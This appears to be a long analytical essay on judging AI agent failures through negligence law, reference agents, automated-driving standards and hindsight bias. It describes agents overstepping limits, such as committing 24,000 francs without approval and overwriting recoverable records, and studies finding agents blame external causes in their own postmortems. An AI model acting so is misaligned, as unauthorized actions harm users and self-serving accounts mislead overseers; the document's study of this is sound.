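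Courts are more likely to side with claimants when a familiar danger causes harm in an unfamiliar way. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), postal workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and he fell in and was severely burned. The House of Lords held the workers' employer responsible because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

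This is difficult to reconcile with *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing* (1964), in which a worker let a cover slip into a vat of molten chemicals. The cover caused no harmful splash, but a minute or two later an unexpected chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a man nearby. The English Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable because a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not. If the judges had grouped both dangers together as "burns from hot liquid", as the judges in *Hughes* grouped the lamp and the explosion, the man would probably have won.

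The American Law Institute, whose summaries of case law many courts follow, gives a more systematic rule in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. A defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In its example, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone, not because she might drop it on her foot, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

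Skipping the copy is careless because the data might be lost for good, so a patient's injury from missing records falls within that risk. Suppose instead that skipping the copy let the migration finish an hour early, so an engineer left work early and had a car crash. The skipped copy would be a but-for cause of the crash, but the hospital would owe the engineer nothing for it.

### Events that intervene

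A defendant sometimes argues that a later event, which lawyers call a superseding cause, broke the connection between the carelessness and the harm. This argument usually fails if the defendant should have guarded against the later event, so the outage cannot excuse the skipped copy.

An attacker's crime does not necessarily excuse a developer. If the developer was careless because it let an agent obey instructions hidden in incoming email, the risk that an attacker would use that weakness is what made the design careless. The developer would have a stronger argument that the crime excuses it if the attacker had bribed an employee and never used the weakness.

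Whoever caused an emergency may also remain liable when someone else responds to it poorly. Suppose the storage provider negligently caused the outage, and the agent then restarted the migration and overwrote the recoverable records. People often make mistakes in emergencies, and courts generally treat such mistakes as foreseeable. The provider could therefore share liability for the records the agent overwrote, unless its contract excludes this.

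Some courts have treated very strange sequences of events as foreseeable. Abungu cites a case in which a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track into a second crash, which injured a passenger. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander as workers removed the taxi.

### An outage at 14:10

These decisions all depend on how generally the court describes the event. Suppose the migration takes an hour, an outage is equally likely to begin in any minute, and other mishaps, such as a failing disk or a mistaken command, destroy the original data in a further 0.5% of migrations, with the same losses as an outage. A copy still costs 2 units.

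| Event | Chance per migration | Expected saving from a copy |
|---|---|---|
| An outage that begins at 14:10 | 0.017% | 0.16 |
| An outage at some time during the migration | 1% | 9.8 |
| Any event that destroys the original data | 1.5% | 14.7 |

If the harm is described as an outage at one particular minute, making a copy of the data looks like a waste of money. The same is true for every other minute, so an operator who reasoned this way would never make a copy and would still lose the data in 1% of migrations.

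A court considering breach can avoid this mistake by counting every event that the same precaution would have guarded against. This can change the verdict. If outages occurred in only 0.1% of migrations, they would not justify a copy by themselves, but outages and the other mishaps together would, because the copy would save an average of 5.9 units.

Proximate cause has no similar calculation. Requiring the defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events would excuse almost everyone, and accepting "something might go wrong" would excuse nobody. Most courts look for a description in between, such as "burns" or "loss of the only copy", but no rule sets how specific it must be. Abungu expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to emphasise the particular chain of events. A postmortem that calls an event unforeseeable should therefore state which description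 of the event it uses.

### Is an unpredictable agent an excuse?

Developers train agents instead of writing rules for every situation, and often cannot predict what an agent will do or explain why it did it. Some legal scholars have concluded that negligence law will therefore struggle with AI. It seems unfair to expect a "reasonable person" to have predicted an action that even the agent's developer could not.

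Herbosch responds that a defendant needs to foresee only the category of harm. AI systems are known to make errors, and the likely consequences of an error are usually obvious from the task. A system that reads medical scans may miss a tumour, and a self-driving car may hit someone. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, has similarly urged courts to hold developers liable at the proximate-cause stage if the developers could have anticipated the general risk.

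Herbosch concedes that this could change if future systems behave in such varied ways that even the category of harm becomes unpredictable. His argument assumes that current systems have specific tasks, but general-purpose agents already write software, do research and serve customers. Even so, an agent's permissions limit the harm it can do. A developer may not know why an agent would delete the wrong records, but it knows that an agent with permission to delete records might delete the wrong ones. That makes the category of harm foreseeable, though it doesn't settle how much the developer should have spent on preventing it.

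Abungu thinks that courts should also change how they decide duty. Developers chose to build systems that are hard to understand because those systems perform better, and they should not benefit in court from the resulting unpredictability. The proposal covers personal injuries caused by agents that work with little or no human oversight. In states where judges examine the particular facts before recognising a duty, they would instead treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable. (Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.)

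In one of Abungu's examples, an agent that schedules operations for a hospital wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Under the fact-specific approach, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular error, and a judge might dismiss the case before trial. Under Abungu's rule, the case would continue to breach and proximate cause, where the developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care or that this injury was unforeseeable.

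Abungu argues that opacity is something developers choose, not a property of the technology, because they could use more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but reject them as less accurate. This argument is less convincing for agents than for simpler systems, since nobody knows how to build a general-purpose agent from a decision tree, and so the developer's real choice is whether to release such an agent at all.

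Another objection, from the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, is that liability for unforeseeable harm won't make people more careful, because they can't guard against what they can't foresee. Abungu replies that compensating injured people also matters and that the proposal keeps foreseeability at the later stages. The change would therefore be modest, since a developer could still win by claiming that its agent was unpredictable, but a jury would decide that claim instead of a judge.

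### Who could have known?

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that foreseeability depends on whose knowledge a court considers. People predict one another's behaviour by imagining what they would do themselves, but this often misleads them when they apply it to AI systems that sound human. When Anthropic let its Claude model run a small office shop, for example, the model stocked up on tungsten cubes. Developers can learn about such tendencies by testing, but they have little incentive to look for them or publish what they find. Rane would therefore require developers that keep their systems private to investigate and document how those systems behave, and would judge each party by what it knew or should have known.

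In 2025, a jury assigned 33% of the responsibility for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot to Tesla and 67% to the driver. Tesla had argued that the driver should have paid attention and intervened. Rane describes the jury as unconvinced by this argument, but the verdict was more divided than that description suggests. Like the methods that split a loss between decision and chance, juries can divide responsibility into percentages, but only among people and organisations at fault, so they assign no share to a storm or a random disk failure.

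Ramakrishnan points out that basing liability on what developers know can discourage the testing that would make harms foreseeable. A company that tests for a danger creates evidence that it knew about it, which a claimant can later use to seek punitive damages (extra payments meant to punish). Ramakrishnan doesn't think courts can solve this, and wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers investigate the risks. Rane also wants regulators to require testing and disclosure, so the two disagree less about the remedy than about how much courts can achieve without it.

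### A foreseeable harm with no known precaution

Even when a harm is foreseeable, negligence can be hard to apply if nobody knows how to prevent it. In a manuscript from July 2026, Weil argues that negligence cannot deal with dangerous behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court could not name a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take. Weil therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was.

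Ramakrishnan replies that not releasing the system is also a precaution. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a cricket ball that injured a passer-by, one judge said that if a club could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all. In Hand's formula, B would then be everything that users and the developer lose if the agent stays off the market. That loss can be very large, and much harder to estimate than the price of a copy.

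Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Developers instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. This evidence is limited because there have been few lawsuits so far, and most concern chatbots. A California law passed in 2025 already rules out one version of the defence Ramakrishnan looked for. Defendants may not escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but they may still dispute foreseeability and causation.

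Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to help claimants who cannot see inside a developer's systems. The jury could infer negligence from an agent's behaviour alone if that behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong when done by a person, or if it clearly violated people's expectations of safety. The doctrine would cover an agent that stole money, but probably not one that skipped a copy, since careful people sometimes do that too. For the skipped copy, the claimant would need evidence about the outage rate and the developer's testing.

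Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence is weakest for disasters that would bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose a basic safety programme that costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, an advanced one that costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, or a comprehensive one that costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Under Hand's formula, the developer should choose the comprehensive programme, because the extra $150 million over the advanced programme prevents an expected $800 million of harm.

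But the developer can't lose more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability, moving from the basic programme to the advanced one would cost $40 million and reduce its expected payments by only $25 million, so it would keep the basic one. Under negligence, meeting the court's standard would free it from all liability, which is worth up to $50 million to it. That is enough to pay for the advanced programme, but not for the comprehensive one, which costs $190 million more than the basic one. These figures support only part of Ramakrishnan's conclusion that negligence encourages both of the stronger programmes. He accepts that liability alone cannot control risks of this size.

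### The European state-of-knowledge defence

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, courts must presume it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This rule resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal.

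Foreseeability returns as a defence, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so it makes no difference what the manufacturer knew or whether a reasonable company would have paid for the research. If a published study had shown that agents of a certain design skip copies when told to save money, a developer could not defend itself by saying that it had never read it.

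An English decision under the older 1985 directive, *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), shows how narrow the defence can be. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some blood carried the infection but had no test to find which bags did. The court held that the defence did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could detect it in a particular bag. If courts in the EU reason the same way, a developer that knows its agents occasionally destroy data will not escape liability by arguing that it could not predict which run would go wrong.

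Under the 1985 directive, courts considered what was discoverable when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. The new directive also counts what becomes discoverable later, while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, for example because the manufacturer supplies updates. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers therefore has to keep up with new research after release. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances, and those that already excluded it, such as Finland and Luxembourg, may continue to exclude it.

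EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law, and it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive therefore still governed in early December 2026. The new directive compensates individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but excludes data used for professional purposes. A patient injured because a hospital's records disappeared could claim, as could someone whose agent deleted their family photographs, but the hospital could not claim for the records themselves.

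## Whose foresight should an AI agent be measured against?

An event is foreseeable if a reasonable decision-maker in the AI agent's position would have allowed for it. An investigator can test this with a reference agent, which is a person, model or rule whose likely conduct in the same situation serves as the standard. Investigators who use different reference agents can reach opposite verdicts on the same decision.

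### Four possible standards

| Standard | What it excuses | What it condemns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own usual conduct | Habitual carelessness | A rare lapse by a careful agent |
| A competent human | Mistakes that careful people also make | Mistakes that careful people avoid |
| Other current models | Mistakes that most models make | Mistakes that most models avoid |
| The best available forecast | Losses from risks that no obtainable information revealed | Any choice that the forecast showed to be worse |

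The agent's own usual behavior is the easiest standard to measure, and comparing against it can show that the agent has become less careful after an update. But an agent that never copies a database always meets this standard, which is why its skill term was zero.

Engineers who make copies out of habit would have made one before the migration, so by the human standard the agent was wrong to skip it. This standard works less well where people and agents have different abilities. An agent can read hundreds of maintenance notices in a minute, but a human can't, so an agent judged by the human standard would be excused for not reading them. A human engineer might also have heard about storage trouble from a colleague, so the investigator has to assume that the imagined engineer had only information the agent could have obtained.

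Comparing the agent with other models shows whether a better one was available, but common practice can itself be careless. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

The best available forecast is the strictest standard. In the variant where the provider's status page warned of a likely outage, an agent that assumed the usual 1% chance of an outage failed this standard, even if every other model would have done the same. The investigator has to limit how much effort the forecast may take, because almost any event is preceded by some sign that a long enough search would have found.

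A postmortem can use more than one standard. If a competent engineer would have copied the data and no current model would have, the agent's decision was poor, but switching to another model won't help.

### The substitution test

Safety investigators can apply the human standard with the substitution test, which Neil Johnston, an aviation human-factors specialist, proposed in 1995 and James Reason later adopted. The investigator imagines someone with the same job and comparable qualifications and experience in the person's place, and asks whether that replacement, seeing events as they unfolded, would probably have acted differently. If not, blaming the individual achieves little, and the investigator should look for causes in the system. Reason suggested putting the question to the person's colleagues.

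Colleagues can only guess what they would have done, and they usually know how the story ended. With AI agents, an investigator can run the substitutes:

1. Choose the decision to examine and restore the agent's instructions, transcript and tools as they were at that moment. The tools must still answer new queries, so that a substitute can look up things the original agent did not.
2. Remove anything that reveals the outcome, such as later log entries or a folder named "incident". The prompt must not hint at the answer either, for example by asking whether a copy is necessary.
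3. Choose the reference agents, the number of runs, what counts as avoiding the failure, and the threshold for calling the decision a misjudgment. Write all of this down before running anything.
4. Run each reference agent several times, with the same tools, permissions and budget as the original.
5. Count the runs that avoided the failure and report the uncertainty.

In the database case, a run should count as avoiding the failure if the agent makes a usable copy before any original records disappear. Data survival is a poor measure because it depends on whether and when the outage recurs in the replay.

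The runs also help define the information set. If 36 of 40 substitutes open the provider's status page before migrating, the warning on it was easy to find, but if only one substitute finds the warning, after 200 queries, it probably was not.

### How certain is the count?

Suppose the investigator runs four models ten times each, and they copy the data in 31 of the 40 runs, or 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 88%. If the investigator had set the threshold at 50%, skipping the copy would count as a misjudgment, because the whole interval is above the threshold. With a threshold of 70%, the result would be inconclusive, because 70% falls inside the interval. Seven copies in ten runs would be inconclusive even at the 50% threshold, because the interval would be about 40% to 89%.

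These intervals assume that the runs are independent, but runs of the same model tend to resemble one another. If three of the models copied every time and the fourth copied once, the result is closer to three models out of four, which has an interval of 19% to 99%. An investigator who wants to generalise about current models needs to test more models rather than run the same four again.

The decision may fail the test without showing that the agent is worse than its competitors. The agent in the example copies in 70% of migrations, close to the panel's 77.5%. Distinguishing those two rates reliably would take more than 500 runs for each.

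The threshold is a matter of judgment that statistics cannot settle. A threshold of half excuses any mistake that most substitutes would make, however easy it was to avoid. If the data were a hospital's only set of records, the investigator might reasonably fault an agent for not making a copy even if only one substitute in five would have made one. Setting the threshold beforehand prevents anyone from choosing it to suit the result.

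### Written standards for automated driving

Regulators of automated vehicles have already had to specify a reference driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, and it requires that they not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It offers two computer models of a competent and careful driver for deciding which collisions are preventable. The models cover three situations: another car cuts in, a car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or a car ahead suddenly brakes.

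In one of the models, the driver notices a car cutting in once that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking reaches full strength, 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, 0.6 seconds later.

These figures can be used to calculate how far ahead a car must cut in for a collision to be preventable. Suppose a car cuts in while the automated car is closing on it at 10 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver brakes and by about 9.5 metres more while the driver slows to the other car's speed, for a total of about 21 metres. A collision is therefore preventable if the car cuts in 25 metres ahead, but not if it cuts in 15 metres ahead. The regulation sets this as a minimum. Automated systems are also expected to prevent some collisions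 that a human could not, and they must avoid any collision they safely can.

The model does not define how rare an event must be to count as unforeseeable. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2022) proposes a way to quantify both parts of the test.

A precise standard can still describe careful people poorly. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 recorded near-crashes in which another car had cut in. Each test removed the human driver's braking from the recording and let a model respond instead. The model described above generally braked later than the humans had, and it crashed three times. The other model braked much earlier than the humans and may be too cautious. Using near-crashes favours the humans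 somewhat, because it leaves out drivers who crashed. But only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes, so this probably explains little of the difference.

### A reference driver that responds to surprise

Fixed reaction times are part of the problem. In experiments where a car ahead braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the traffic situation, mainly the gap between the cars, explained 88% of that variation. It can also be unclear when to start measuring the reaction time. If a car approaching from a side road fails to slow down, there may be no single moment when the danger appears.

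The robotaxi company Waymo uses a reference driver called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict). NIEON's response time starts at the first surprising evidence. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes surprise as a violation of expectations about, for example, another driver's behaviour. One measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the driver had assigned to what happened. In base 2, an event with a 1% probability has a surprise of 6.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for an event with a 50% probability. The reference driver becomes more convinced of the danger as surprising evidence accumulates, and brakes or swerves once that belief passes a threshold.

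Surprise depends on what the driver expected. Similarly, a software agent that assumes its tools always work will take longer to recognise a failing tool than an agent that expects occasional faults. An investigator who borrows this method should therefore use the reference agent's expectations. Otherwise, the investigator will excuse the original agent's slow response because of its poor assumptions.

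In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain how Waymo uses NIEON as a pass mark. The car must do at least about as well as NIEON overall within each group of similar situations, but not in every situation. They acknowledge that NIEON is always attentive, which no human is. The simulation also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best outcome as NIEON's result, whereas a human has to choose without knowing the outcomes.

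Waymo has tested its system against this driver, NIEON, in simulations of fatal crashes that happened over ten years in Chandler, Arizona. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo's system prevented 12 of 16 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%. A difference of two collisions could easily be chance. The lower injury risk in every simulated case is better evidence, although Waymo designed both the system and the NIEON standard.

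The comparison covers only the emergency itself. Scanlon and colleagues explain that NIEON, the reference driver, starts with the same speed and position as Waymo's car. If the car was going too fast for the conditions, NIEON was too, so the comparison will not reveal the mistake.

This limitation matters in real investigations. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old crossing the road near a school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Comparing the car with a reference driver that starts at the same speed can test how well the car braked, but not whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly. The same problem arises with the database agent if the investigator restores the run to a point after the decision to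 skip the copy, because every substitute then starts without a copy.

### "Careful and competent" in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

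In the June consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government proposed requiring automated vehicles only to match careful and competent drivers. It argued that nobody had defined or measured a higher standard, and that adding one could delay vehicles that would save lives. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the careful-and-competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some respondents wanted a more ambitious standard.

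The government also found no agreed definition of "careful and competent". Its draft instead lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific standard: a driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British consultation closed in September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the final principles to reach Parliament in 2027.

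The United Nations adopted broader rules for automated driving in June 2026. They require performance that matches or exceeds a competent human driver's (UN News, 2026). Draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers decide how to apply that standard and treats no method as better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same rule by comparing their cars with quite different drivers.

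### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. She was crossing against the signal and had stopped in traffic when a human driver in another lane hit her. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the human driver fled. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath it.

The robotaxi had no influence on the first driver, so the throw was an exogenous shock. At 20 mph, a driver with the 1.15-second delay in the UN model would cover about 10 metres before starting to brake. The model was not designed for city streets, but if a similar delay applies there, a driver who started reacting only at the throw would have had little chance of stopping in a short distance. A careful driver might have slowed earlier, on seeing a person standing in the road. The reports that Cruise commissioned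 did not cover safety engineering, so they do not settle whether the robotaxi should have slowed earlier.

The dragging is easier to judge. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the robotaxi failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged its own position (summarised in Carrier Management, 2024). The robotaxi treated the impact as a side collision and moved about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph to reach the kerb, although it was already in the kerbside lane.

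The car had much of the information it needed. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the woman's feet and lower legs were in one camera's view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. Exponent found no fault in the sensors and concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating, so pulling over was a misjudgment by the human standard.

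*On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that the law firm behind the main report had both Cruise and General Motors as clients, which is a reason for caution about anything in the report that favours them. But the finding about the dragging goes against Cruise's interests, and Cruise's own recall supports it. Cruise told NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, that 950 vehicles had the defective software and that an update would have kept the robotaxi stationary. The dragging was therefore preventable, but a fix written afterwards does not by itself show that Cruise should have foreseen it.

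Labeling the whole incident "hit-and-run driver" leaves out the robotaxi's decision to move with a person under it, while "robotaxi error" implies that the robotaxi should also have avoided the initial impact.

### Judging the design instead

The robotaxi moved because its designers had made pulling over a normal response to a collision. An investigator could therefore examine that design instead of asking what a reasonable driver would have done in those seconds. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" of this kind for AI agents. It requires developers to build in four safeguards:

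- **Confirmation:** before doing anything irreversible, expensive, legally significant or likely to affect other people, the agent describes the action and waits for approval.
- **Visible uncertainty:** when a person may rely on the agent's advice, the agent shows its sources and how confident it is.
- **Regular checks:** during long tasks, the system verifies that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal.
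- **Reliable logs:** the developer or operator keeps records of instructions, actions and approvals that nobody can secretly alter.

In one of Yao's examples, a user wanted a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the user slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. An investigator applying the standard need only ask whether the system allowed the agent to make a large financial commitment without approval, not whether a reasonable agent would have expected the user to object.

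This makes the standard easier to apply. Yao argues that judges and juries can check whether a safeguard exists but usually lack the expertise to judge a model's outputs. Developers also don't have to predict what will cause harm, because deleting the original records is irreversible whatever the outage rate. A confirmation step before the deletion would have given someone a chance to notice there was no copy.

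People may not use that chance because, as Yao acknowledges, they may get used to approving every request. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard against court decisions. Users may also switch the agent to an autonomous mode. Under Yao's proposal, an informed choice to do so can shift some responsibility to the user, but it does not give the agent unlimited permission. Because the company that keeps the logs is often the one facing a claim, Yao would let courts treat missing records as evidence against it.

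An agent can have all four safeguards and still make a poor decision, so a trainer who wants to improve the agent also has to judge the decision. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests looking at both. It treats a system's predictions as a stand-in for foresight and its safety design as a stand-in for the care people took in building it.

### When the reference agents mislead

Models with similar training may make the same mistake. Suppose the instruction to keep costs low leads every reference model to skip the copy, and none of the 40 runs avoids the failure. The confidence interval for the avoidance rate then runs from zero to 9%, and the loss looks unforeseeable. More runs would narrow the interval, but skipping the copy would still be a mistake, because copying is better by 7.8 units on average. The investigator can guard against this by calculating expected values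 where possible, and by including a human expert or a simple rule such as "copy before deleting" among the reference agents.

Newer models can also raise the standard after the event. Suppose the models available on the day of the migration would have copied in 30% of runs, and their successors would copy in 95%. With a threshold of half, investigators would excuse the decision not to copy at first, but fault it a year later using the newer models. The newer result is useful to a team considering an upgrade, but it is an unfair test of the original choice. Investigators should use models that were available at the time, which may be impossible if the company hosting them has withdrawn them. An operator can prepare by running a fixed panel of models on typical decisions and saving the results.

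A newer model may even have read about the incident during training. If so, removing the outcome from the transcript doesn't hide it, because the model may recognise the case and copy the data for that reason. To test for this, the investigator can change the names and other incidental details and see whether the model still copies the data as often. Using only models trained before the incident is safer, but models from the same period are more likely to share a blind spot.

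## Does knowing the outcome distort the judgement?

An investigator is supposed to judge an AI agent's decision by what the agent could have known, but usually starts the investigation knowing how the run ended. That knowledge can distort the verdict in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the failure seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias makes the decision seem worse even if the investigator correctly estimates how likely the failure was.

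Hindsight bias is most likely to change the verdict on close decisions. Suppose hindsight leads an investigator to put the outage rate in the database example at 5% instead of 1%. Skipping the copy then looks 47 units worse on average than making it, instead of 7.8, but it is a mistake at either rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, skipping the copy would have been sensible, and an investigator who put the rate at 0.3% would wrongly call it a misjudgment.

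### People who know the ending

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). Students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four outcomes, such as a British victory or a stalemate. The online essay *Hindsight bias* explains that four groups each heard that a different outcome had occurred, and a fifth group heard no outcome. The fifth group gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while students who heard that the British had won gave it 57%.

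Fischhoff found that people who were told one of four possible endings to a story thought that ending more likely, whether or not it was true. The ending also changed which details of the story seemed relevant to them. They were largely unaware of these effects, and overestimated both what they would have known without the ending and what people who hadn't been told it knew. An engineer's sincere claim that "I would have seen that coming" is therefore weak evidence that the outage was foreseeable.

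Researchers often report such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful 2021 replication with 890 people and an average d of 0.60. At that size, if we randomly picked one person who knows the outcome and one who doesn't, the first would give it a higher probability about two times in three. A second entry, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, reports a d of 0.40 for a related experiment with 608 people. The first entry also lists two failed replications, but their descriptions are so similar that they may be the same study. Hindsight bias therefore appears to be moderate in size, and it may not show up in every group.

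Baron and Hershey tested outcome bias by asking people to judge decisions after telling them the odds. In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. People judged the physician's thinking to be better when the patient survived than when he died, although they had the same information about the risk in both versions. When asked, people said they should not take the outcome into account. Giving a reviewer the correct outage rate is therefore not enough to prevent outcome bias.

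*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested the question in a setting closer to a negligence trial. Participants read about a city deciding whether to pay someone to watch a drawbridge that could block a river and cause a flood. The instructions defined the precaution as necessary if the chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Among people who judged the decision in advance, 24% thought the city should take the precaution. Among people who learned that the city had not taken it and that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. In a third group, which also learned of the flood but was warned about hindsight bias, 56% found the city negligent.

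### Language models that know the ending

Language models now review many agent runs, so it matters whether knowing the outcome distorts their judgement too. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated on language models an experiment that Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń had run on people. Participants read about someone taking a risk and estimated the probability of harm. They then learned whether the harm had occurred, estimated the probability again, and rated the person's recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment.

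People in the two groups gave similar estimates at first, but their later judgements differed according to the outcome, with a d of at most 0.83. The effects were much larger in GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, where d ranged from 1.43 to 5.97 across six measures. The fourth model, Gemini Pro, changed only its probability judgements, but it gave just 28 usable answers in 100 attempts.

Those figures make the contrast with people look somewhat larger than it is, because the models' answers varied about half as much as people's, and a smaller spread produces a larger d even if the ratings shift by the same amount. The models are also three years old.

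*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin et al., 2024) tested 20 models on decisions that managers might face. Every model showed some hindsight bias, with scores from 0.12 to 0.53 and an average of 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Larger models were not necessarily much less biased. The largest Llama model scored 0.32, and one about a fiftieth of its size scored 0.36.

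More recently, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) gave models clinical timelines that included events after the point being judged. These later events shifted the models' judgements, according to a summary in *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026). This resembles an ordinary postmortem, where the reviewer receives the whole trajectory and has to ignore the end of it.

Model judges may also excuse poor reasoning that leads to a correct result. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* (2026) calls this "fallacy oversight". In its example, a model concludes that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits. This is true, but the same reasoning would fail on other numbers. A judge with this bias would approve an agent that skipped the copy if no outage followed.

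### When an agent explains its own failure

People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and personal faults for other people's, a tendency psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. An agent that writes its own postmortem may similarly favour a different explanation from an outside reviewer.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures that could reasonably have had either an internal or an external cause. In one, a program timed out, and either a slow server or a fault in the code could have caused it. Each model judged every failure twice, once playing the agent that had failed and once playing an outside auditor, and each time had to choose between an internal and an external cause.

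Half of the accounts involved one agent planning a task and another carrying it out. The results for these 100 cases show how much the role mattered:

| Model | Blamed an external cause as the agent | Blamed an external cause as the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61 | 38 |

The pattern was weaker when the agent had been working for a person. In those 100 cases, GPT-5.1 blamed an external cause in five cases from the agent's viewpoint and in one from the auditor's. It blamed the agent from both viewpoints in 94 cases, so a self-written postmortem can also be too harsh on the agent.

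The accounts had no correct answers, so this experiment shows that the role changes the verdict, but it can't show which verdict is better. The models were also playing assigned roles rather than reviewing their own runs. Still, a team that lets the database agent explain the lost data should expect it to blame a storage outage more often than an independent reviewer would.

Li, Wu and colleagues then trained a small model to state its first explanation, argue against it, and reconcile the two using the evidence. They tested it on tasks with a known cause of failure. The agent either lacked a necessary document or had everything it needed and reasoned badly. On financial questions, the trained model identified the cause correctly in 71.2% of cases, compared with 54.9% for the best larger model they tested. In 5.4% of cases, it blamed outside causes when acting as the agent but not otherwise,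 compared with 13.5% for the larger model that did this least. But on database queries, the two shares were almost equal, at 10.2% and 10.4%, and the trained model's verdict still changed with its role in 21.9% of cases.

### False cues and missed defects

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether model judges that can inspect the evidence themselves still depend on what others say about a run. The four judges could run code, query databases and open the files an agent had left behind. Each judge first gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed its task, then reviewed the same run again with a note saying that an expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

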